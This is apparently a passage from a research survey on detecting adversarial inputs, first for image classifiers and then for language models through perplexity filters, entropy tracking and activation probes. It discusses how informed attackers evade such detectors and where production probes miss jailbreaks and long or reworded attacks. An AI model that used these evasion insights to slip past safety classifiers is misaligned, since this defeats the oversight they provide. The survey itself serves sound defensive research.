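|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LiBRe | 100% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Spread of softmax outputs instead of hidden features | 70.8% | 10.7% | 36.1% | 65.0% |
| One copy per batch of images instead of per image | 43.3% | 82.0% | 88.7% | 24.7% |
| Simpler network, no noise training | 2.9% | 73.8% | 94.3% | 2.1% |
| Simpler network with noise training | 99.0% | 92.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

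Noise training raised the simpler network's AUC on FGSM from 2.9% to 99.0%, so the way Deng and colleagues trained the uncertainty mattered more than the Bayesian approximation behind it. The choice of measurement mattered just as much. When they measured the spread of the softmax outputs instead, the AUC on C&W fell from 98.5% to 10.7%, the same reversal that made earlier uncertainty scores fail. LiBRe needs no attack examples, but it therefore still depends on a well-chosen feature.

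A budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one, and LiBRe does less well on smaller changes. In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) retested LiBRe on ImageNet at 4/255 and got an AUC of 95.3% on PGD, 90.4% on C&W and 87.2% on AutoAttack. When they generated the adversarial images with a different network, a ResNet-101, the AUC on BIM was 71.6%. They designed a competing detector and may not have tuned LiBRe as carefully as their own.

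Because the noise training teaches the network to be uncertain about noisy images, it will probably flag harmless noise too, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Deng and colleagues' main experiments don't test this, because they compare adversarial images only with clean ones.

None of those experiments includes an informed attacker. The attacks target the average prediction of all 20 copies, which is the right target for fooling the classifier, but they aren't designed to lower U(x). Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack lowered the uncertainty of other Bayesian networks with little trouble. U(x) has a gradient like any other output, so the same attack would be easy to run against LiBRe.

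LiBRe runs quickly. A batch of 32 ImageNet pictures took 0.035 seconds on the ordinary network and just over 0.06 seconds with LiBRe, while Monte Carlo dropout with 20 full passes took at least 12 times as long as LiBRe. The method also works outside classification. On a network that locates objects in photographs, its AUC was between 93.6% and 97.2% on four attacks, though the locations became slightly less accurate.

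### A model of clean images

Unlike LiBRe, which is tied to the classifier it protects, Zhang and colleagues' own detector does not use the classifier and checks only whether an image looks natural. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise added to clean ones. In training, the model also learns the gradient ∇ log p_t(x) for each noise level t, where p_t is the distribution of clean images after noise of level t is added. This gradient points from x towards more probable images and tends to be longer when x is far from them.

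At any one noise level, the lengths for clean and adversarial images overlap a good deal. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many levels and call the result the expected perturbation score:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\left[\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]$$

S(x) is a vector with as many entries as the image has pixel values. To turn it into one number, the detector compares it with the vectors S(x₁), ..., S(x_n) of a set of clean images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two samples:

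$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k\big(S(x_i), S(x_j)\big) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i} k\big(S(x_i), S(x)\big) + k\big(S(x), S(x)\big)$$

The kernel k measures the similarity of two vectors. The first term is the same for every new image, and with a Gaussian kernel the last term always equals 1, so only the middle term can change the ranking. That term is the average similarity between the new image and the clean ones, which is the same measure as Feinman and colleagues' kernel density. But here the features come from the diffusion model, and the detector compares the image with clean images in general instead of those from one predicted class.

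Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about an idealised case in which clean images follow a bell curve with the same variance, σ_x², in every direction. A perturbation ε then shifts the average value of S(x) by

$$\mu_S = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_t^2 \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2}\right]$$

in the direction opposite to the perturbation. Here γ_t is how much the process shrinks the image at level t, and σ_t² is the variance of the noise it adds. Heavy noise makes the shift smaller, which explains why the detector uses only the lowest 20 of 1,000 noise levels on CIFAR-10 and the lowest 50 on ImageNet. The formula doesn't depend on where ε came from, though. Random noise of the same size would shift S(x) just as far, so the theorem is about detecting any change to an image and says nothing specific to attacks.

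The experiments on ImageNet used a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255. These are some of the AUCs:

| Score | FGSM | BIM | BIM, L2 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density on the classifier's activations | 71.0% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| Length of the gradient at one noise level | 98.3% | 72.1% | 67.6% | 91.5% |
| Length of the averaged gradient | 99.9% | 92.2% | 71.7% | 99.4% |
| Full detector | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

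The length of the averaged gradient is a handcrafted summary of a learned feature, and it discards the direction. Discarding the direction lowered the score by 28 points on the L2 version of BIM. The full detector also scored at least 99.98% on images made with a different network, where kernel density on activations scored as low as 58.5%. Good features of clean images evidently transfer between attacks and classifiers much better than features of one classifier's activations.

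It is less clear how much the full detector relies on attack examples. The diffusion model learns only from clean images, but the kernel is a small network, and such kernels usually learn from samples of both groups they separate, here clean and adversarial images. The averaged length needs no kernel, so its results are more reliable evidence of how well detection works with clean data alone.

The attacks were also fairly mild, since the iterative ones ran for only five steps. AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues call "adaptive", adapts its step sizes to the classifier but doesn't take the detector into account. An attacker who knew about the detector would also have to reduce the discrepancy, which means computing gradients through the diffusion model. That takes a lot of computation but is possible, and *USAD* cites later work as showing that the detector is vulnerable to such attacks.

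The detector also has to run the diffusion model on every image. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) observes that better detection has often meant a longer running time. It adds that even well-trained detectors struggle with adversarial images produced by generative models. This is a concern for a method that judges images by how natural they look.

### Checking one layer against another

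A smaller model of clean data that needs less computation can work on the classifier's activations instead of the pixels. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trains a separate autoencoder at each of several hidden layers to rebuild the activations of clean images. The autoencoders should do badly at rebuilding activations that don't fit the clean pattern. The deepest layers separated clean and adversarial images best, as Ma and colleagues had found with LID.

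Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), whose detector Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, list among methods that use layer-wise responses, model the relation between layers. They predict a network's later activations from its earlier ones. If h₁ is an early layer's activations, h₂ a later layer's and g the prediction model, the suspicion score is the error

$$e(x) = \lVert h_2(x) - g(h_1(x)) \rVert$$

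For the panda image labelled "gibbon", the prediction model g predicts the later activations of a panda, but the actual activations are more like a gibbon's, so the error is large. Katzir and Elovici's detector used the same mismatch but had to store clean activations at every layer, whereas a prediction model needs only its own weights. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also looks for inconsistency between layers and is designed to add minimal overhead.

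Because the detector is trained on clean activations, the designer doesn't have to choose an attack, but still chooses the layers and assumes that an attack must break the usual relation between them. An attacker who knows g can include e(x) in the quantity he minimises, and would succeed if some image within the budget has consistent activations and the wrong label. Sabour and colleagues showed that an attacker has a lot of control over one hidden layer. It is less clear whether he can keep two layers consistent, so a detector of this kind should be tested directly against an attack that tries to do so.

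### Describing tampering in words

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) detect adversarial images with CLIP, a public model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to a sentence that describes it. They noticed that small adversarial changes move an image's vector in a fairly consistent direction, and that certain phrases lie in that direction. Their detector does not use the protected classifier, and it is "zero-shot", meaning that it is not trained to detect attacks.

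The detector has ten fixed phrases, among them "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering". It scores an image as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each phrase's vector. This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.
2. Standardise each similarity using 200 clean images. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to a phrase with a standard deviation of 0.01, an image at 0.23 gets a 3.
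3. Add up the ten results, with weights taken from the first principal component of the clean images' similarities.

The principal component is the direction in which the clean images vary most. Attacked images don't necessarily move in that direction, so its usefulness here is an empirical finding.

Krakover and colleagues attacked four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The attacks with a fixed budget used 8/255. Square is an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs and no gradients. The AUCs were:

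| Classifier attacked | FGSM | PGD | BIM | AutoAttack | C&W | DeepFool | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.64% | 99.67% | 99.44% | 99.75% | 78.03% | 77.55% | 93.61% |
| ResNet-34 | 94.70% | 98.01% | 96.27% | 96.79% | 86.27% | 85.64% | 95.57% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.24% | 98.16% | 97.76% | 98.39% | 77.31% | 78.62% | 97.84% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.80% | 95.38% | 83.18% | 97.87% | 62.83% | 63.47% | 98.24% |

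For comparison, they ran a Mahalanobis detector without tuning it to each attack. On ResNet-34, its average AUC was 38.92%, against 93.32% for the CLIP detector. Its AUC on PGD was only 13.14%, another case in which a detector usually scored clean inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones. On ConvNeXt-Tiny the two were close (83.43% against 84.97%), and a Mahalanobis detector tuned to each attack beat the CLIP detector, with 88.85%.

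The weak results on C&W and DeepFool have two possible causes. Krakover and colleagues found that these attacks concentrate their changes along the edges in a picture, while the other attacks' changes look more like noise, which CLIP is sensitive to. But C&W and DeepFool also search for the smallest change that works, while the other attacks could make changes as large as the limit allowed. Krakover and colleagues' measurements show that CLIP's vectors move less when the change is smaller. Testing all the attacks with changes scaled to the same size would separate the two explanations.

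The phrases are a new form of handcrafted feature. "An image with noise" worked but "A noisy image" did not, although they mean the same thing. Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases by hand, based on their performance on a validation set. They also chose the principal-component weighting by comparing four rules on attacked images, and the chosen rule's figures in that comparison are identical to their reported DeiT-Small results. Choosing the rule this way probably makes little difference, because the next best rule averaged less than a point lower. Still, attacks influenced the design, even though the finished detector needs only clean images.

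Scoring takes about 9 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card. Like FeatureLens, the detector can protect a classifier whose owner reveals nothing about it. However, Krakover and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how the detector works, and hiding the classifier would not stop one. CLIP's weights and the ten phrases are public, so an attacker can compute the score's gradient and use it to lower the score while fooling the classifier.

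### A verifier trained against attacks on itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far start by assuming an informed attacker. Their system has two networks of the same design. A fixed classifier, f, produces the label. A verifier, g, starts as a copy of f and learns to assess whether that label is believable.

During training, the program attacks both networks at once. For an image x with true label y, it picks a wrong class r and searches within 8/255 of x for an image u that minimises

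$$\ell\big(f(u), r\big) - \ell\big(g(u), y\big) + 0.05\, G(u, r)$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss. A low first term means that the classifier answers r. Subtracting the second term favours images on which the verifier no longer recognises y. G is a penalty on images whose activations look unlike those of a genuine member of class r.

This penalty is the handcrafted part. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 late-layer activations in the classifier that best distinguish genuine members of the class from attacked images meant to be classified as it. Their typical values on clean images form the class's "activation signature". Including G in the search pushes the attacked images' activations towards the signature of the wrong class, so the verifier has to learn from attacked images that closely resemble genuine members of that class in these activations.

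The verifier then trains to give the true label y for each attacked image. It also trains on clean images, and on matching the classifier's probabilities for them. In use, the system discards the signatures. If the classifier answers ŷ, the suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the same class:

$$A(x) = 1 - g_{\hat{y}}(x)$$

If the classifier labels an image "gibbon" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.98 and the system rejects the image. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set on held-out clean images to reject about 5% of them.

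Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier and four fixed scores on CIFAR-10, each against a PGD attack aimed at that detector. "Energy" is a score that combines all the logits, and the Mahalanobis version ignores correlations between activations. The last column is the share of attacks that the detector accepted, out of those that fooled the classifier.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks that got past |
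|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.10% | 57.23% |
| Verifier trained without signatures | 83.24% | 51.07% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.03% | 98.00% |
| Energy | 1.92% | 99.27% |
| Top softmax value | 2.72% | 99.37% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55% | 100.00% |

The attacked images evaded the fixed scores' thresholds and nearly always scored as less suspicious than clean images. The same kind of attack succeeded against the verifier a little more than half the time, which is a large improvement but still far from protection. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught 21.53% of the attacks.

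Removing the signatures raised the AUC by about four points, and fewer attacks went undetected. The signatures' only benefit was to improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images. So the signatures, the part of the system most like the detectors of 2017 and 2018, made detection slightly worse, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far used them only to shape the training images.

Adversarial training mattered far more. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it cut the AUC from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the share of attacks that evaded detection from 53.80% to 99.80%. This is a weak control because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. Without adversarial training, the two probably stay nearly identical and make the same mistakes. The result shows that the copy needs this training, but an independently trained second network might have done better without it.

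The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier that checks an ordinary one. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.70%, close to the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training in 2017. The system keeps the labels of the ordinary classifier, which was right on 93% of clean images, but it requires a second network and rejects some inputs. The figures imply a robust accuracy of only about 31% at 8/255, so Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt them.

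Two other attacks that were not used to train the verifier got 57.10% and 57.50% of their images past it, almost the same as PGD. Both targeted the verifier and were limited to 8/255 in L-infinity. A C&W-style attack with an L2 budget of 3.0 did much better, getting 95.63% of its images past the verifier on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false-positive rate, the verifier caught only 2.73% of this attack's images, so it flagged them less often than clean images, even though its AUC was 64.54%.

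The L2 result varied a lot between datasets, with 94.53% of images getting past the verifier on SVHN but only 37.60% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. The training attacks could change each value by at most 8/255, which adds up to an L2 distance of 1.74 on a 32 × 32 colour image like those in SVHN and 5.2 on a 96 × 96 image from STL-10. An L2 budget of 3.0 is therefore well beyond the changes used in training on SVHN, but fairly small on STL-10. If this explanation is right, the verifier learned to withstand a certain amount of change, and its failure has as much to do with the amount as with the norm.

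### Agreement between networks, and tests on batches

A second network can also serve as a check without any adversarial training, if it is given a different version of the image. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, run one network on the original image and a twin, retrained on compressed images, on a compressed copy. Compression removes part of an adversarial perturbation, so the two networks' outputs should differ more for an attacked image than for a clean one. They report detecting between 97% and 100% of images from seven attacks on three datasets. However, they set the threshold so that every clean test image passed, so the lack of false alarms results from that choice. Their comparison with other methods also mixes measures, since the 98.5% they list for LiBRe on C&W is an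 AUC and their own figures are detection rates. They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, although Bryniarski and colleagues had already evaded a similar one.

USAD tests a batch of recent inputs, rather than single images, against a reference set of clean ones. It compares how widely the two sets' features spread and how much those features change when random noise is added to the images. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and measures how large a difference arises by chance. This holds false alarms to 5% of batches and requires no attack examples. In its designers' tests, an informed attacker lowered the detection rate for batches of ten adversarial images at 4/255 from 100% to 81.8%, but the rate was 99.8% with batches of 20.

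Those batches contained only adversarial images. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, USAD flagged 35% of batches under an ordinary PGD attack. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, most batches of 50 contain none and nearly all the others contain one, which the test would be unlikely to detect. The test also doesn't identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the inputs, such as a new camera, may trigger it. The method is therefore better suited to a service that expects many attacks at once than to one that must stop a single adversarial image.

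### What each method needs

| Detector | Needs attack examples | Needs the classifier's internals | Cost at run time | Tested against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiBRe | No, trains on random noise | Yes, replaces and retrains the last block | Just under twice an ordinary pass | No |
| Expected perturbation score | Not for the diffusion model, possibly for the kernel | No | A diffusion model run at many noise levels | Not by its designers; *USAD* cites attacks that work |
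| CLIP with ten phrases | Not to run, but attacks influenced its design | No | About 9 milliseconds per image | No |
| Verifier | Yes, generates them during training | For training only | One extra network pass | Yes; on CIFAR-10, 57% got past in L-infinity and 96% in L2 |
| Compressed twin | Not for training | Yes, last-layer features | Two networks, each run on several noisy copies | No |
| USAD | No | Yes, last hidden layer | Several noisy copies of each image, and a test per batch | Yes; flagged 82% of batches of ten |

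## Uncertainty and activation detectors for language models

Language models face adversarial inputs too. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, to make the model follow that instruction instead of the user's. The uncertainty and activation measurements used on image models can also be taken from language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A detector can measure the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, and can read its activations for every token at every layer.

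### What changes when the input is text

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255, because an attacker can only replace one word with another. It also has no agreed perturbation budget, since one changed word can reverse a sentence's meaning, a complete rewrite can preserve it, and many jailbreaks have no clean original to measure from. Tramèr's check therefore cannot be applied directly, because it compares a detector with classifiers at half the detector's budget.

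Designers also have to decide what to detect. An altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so the detector only has to find the alteration. But in a prompt, harmful intent and adversarial form are separate. "How do I build a bomb?" is harmful but undisguised, while a question about cooking followed by a string of random symbols is odd in form but harmless.

Fomin (2026) compared several detectors in *When Benchmarks Lie* and found that a detector built for one kind of malicious prompt can miss another. LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier for harmful conversations, caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. ProtectAI's Guard v2, a text classifier trained on prompt injections, caught none of the harmful requests. A detection rate for "malicious prompts" therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the test.

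### Perplexity

The simplest uncertainty score for text is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens probability p_i, based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 have a perplexity of about 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last probability were 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 32.

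Perplexity is a poor measure of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, an early language model: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does.

This made perplexity a good match for the automated jailbreaks of 2023, which added a string of optimised tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain and colleagues found that a perplexity filter caught all of these prompts. But it also let through every prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language, so it did not detect harmful content itself.

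They also tested a windowed version, which scores short stretches of text separately. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35, but the perplexity of a window over the last 20 tokens is 5,000.

Harmless text can be unexpected too. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) reports that Alon and Kamfonas found a high false-positive rate when they relied on perplexity alone. Perplexity can also miss fluent attacks, because their ordinary sentences are fairly predictable to a language model. In Google DeepMind's tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on unreadable injections and poorly on readable ones.

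A newer detector looks for a change within the prompt instead of a high average. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the entropy of the model's prediction at each token. It standardises this entropy against the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that come before the user's text. A running total then accumulates the standardised values z_t:

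$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

With an allowance k of 0.5, three consecutive values of 2 raise the total from 0 to 1.5, then 3, then 4.5, while a single 2 followed by a −1 returns it to 0. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, and the point where the total starts to rise shows roughly where an adversarial suffix begins.

The test used 1,012 adversarial and 1,012 benign prompts per model, matched for perplexity. The new detector had a higher F1 score than both kinds of perplexity filter on all six models. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The second share would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. The detector needs no training, but its thresholds were chosen partly by F1, which requires attack examples. It detects an abrupt change, so a jailbreak written in the same fluent style throughout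 may not trigger it.

### Linear probes in production

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with the weights fitted to examples labelled harmful or harmless. It uses the same logistic regression as the earlier image detectors, but applies it to thousands of raw activations instead of a few handcrafted scores. Running it takes very little compute because the language model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

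In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a production system around such a probe to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe uses activations from every layer, so the designer doesn't have to choose one, and using fewer layers gave worse results. It scores each token while the model is writing its reply and averages over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. Because it uses the reply as well as the prompt, it can detect an attack from the resulting output.

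They tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. Anthropic had not used any of these people's exchanges for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. A separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The training data may still have included the same attack techniques, so this test is easier than one that holds out a whole style of attack.

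In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku-based classifier, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weight. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-positive rate would be a hundredth of the 5% in the earlier base-rate example. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

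Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Red-teaming of an earlier two-stage system without a probe found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, but the counts are too small to show that the probe made the system more robust. There is much better evidence that the probe reduced the compute the system needs.

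*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows more clearly where probes fail. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts or jailbreaks. The long test prompts had up to a million tokens and were mostly computer code, and the attack versions contained a harmful request somewhere in the text. The table gives the share of attacks each method missed and, in the last column, the share of ordinary long prompts it flagged by mistake.

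| Classifier | Short attacks | Long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks reworded by an AI | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
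| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, probably because it averages the scores of all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and 899,900 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, did only a little better. The windowed probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, so harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the harmful ones. It builds on a design from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

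Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they offer more chances for one. Another of Kramár and colleagues' probes, which used the highest single-token score, caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also cut its miss rate on them to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

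The windowed probe had more trouble with multi-turn and reworded attacks than with long inputs. It missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such attacks, and 42% of the reworded ones. Sending the 8% of queries on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

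### Prompts from unfamiliar datasets

Both companies could train on large and varied collections of prompts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors trained on much narrower data. A support vector machine trained on the last layer's activations for one harmful and one harmless dataset correctly classified at least 98% of new prompts from the same datasets. But on Llama-3.1-8B, a detector trained on one set of harmful prompts caught only 29.0% of those in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench.

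A badly placed threshold might explain some of these misses, but not the worst ones. A detector on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged 10.2% of an unfamiliar set of harmless instructions. Changing the threshold is unlikely to fix a detector that scores harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues then examined what the detectors had learned instead. They kept each prompt's structure but replaced its harmful content, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The detectors still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers reworded these prompts to remove the familiar phrasing, most of the false alarms disappeared. The detectors also reacted to alarming words, flagging between 40% and 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

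More varied training data helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained linear probes, leaving out one whole dataset at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 91.2% when the test dataset was new. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop was also hard to predict. The probe caught 98.9% of one set of injections on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on Qwen-3.5-2B.

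Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising a prompt's source dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. This can't fully explain the loss, which was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identified datasets, but none eliminated the loss.

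Known attacks influence these probes most clearly through the labelled attack examples used to train them. Nobody had to choose a formula for harmfulness, but the probes learned whatever separated the labelled prompts, as Metzen and colleagues' image detector had done with labelled images.

A small change to the input can recover some of the loss. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's text asking the model to classify it, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. They again held out whole datasets, and scored nine that contained attacks. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement seems to come from asking the model to classify the text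 rather than from naming the danger.

There is less evidence for languages other than English. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) cites a finding that over 90% of publications on language-model security cover only English, and reports that the text classifier Prompt-Guard-86M is less effective on translated prompts. Detectors that use activations may transfer better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect indirect injections in one language worked well in a second. Results from one pair of languages can't show whether this holds for languages that a model handles less well.

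### Scores fitted only to ordinary prompts

An anomaly score measures how far an input is from ordinary ones, so it doesn't need labelled attacks. The formulas are often the same as those used for images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), for example, applies Mahalanobis distance to each layer's activations, with trusted data as the reference. The approach assumes that attacks look unusual and harmless prompts don't.

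*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tracks a prompt through the model's layers, much as Katzir and Elovici did with images. It records how the prompt's nearest benign neighbours rank at each layer, then applies an outlier detector trained only on benign prompts to the resulting sequence. On Llama2-7B, an older model, the method caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that looked malicious. These false alarm rates are much lower than the 40–80% that Wang and colleagues found, though the models and prompts were different.

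A direct comparison with a linear probe is less favourable. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) converted activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then fitted anomaly scores to about 206,000 safe examples. One score clusters the safe examples and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre, using only the features that are active most often.

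On LLaMA3-8B this score had an AUC of 93.7%, not far below the 97.2% of a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. At a 5% false-positive rate, however, it caught only 45.7% of unsafe examples, while the probe caught 90.5% and Mahalanobis distance caught 40.9%. Chen and colleagues read the activations at the end of the model's reply, so all these detectors may have been responding to the answer as well as the prompt.

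The hypothesis behind the score failed when the harmless inputs changed. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the safe examples had not covered, and the AUC fell to between 26.5% and 75.0% across six models. On some models, the new harmless text scored as more suspicious than the unsafe examples. Adjusting the score for each cluster raised the AUC to at least 96.2%, but this used 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, so the detector again needed unsafe examples.
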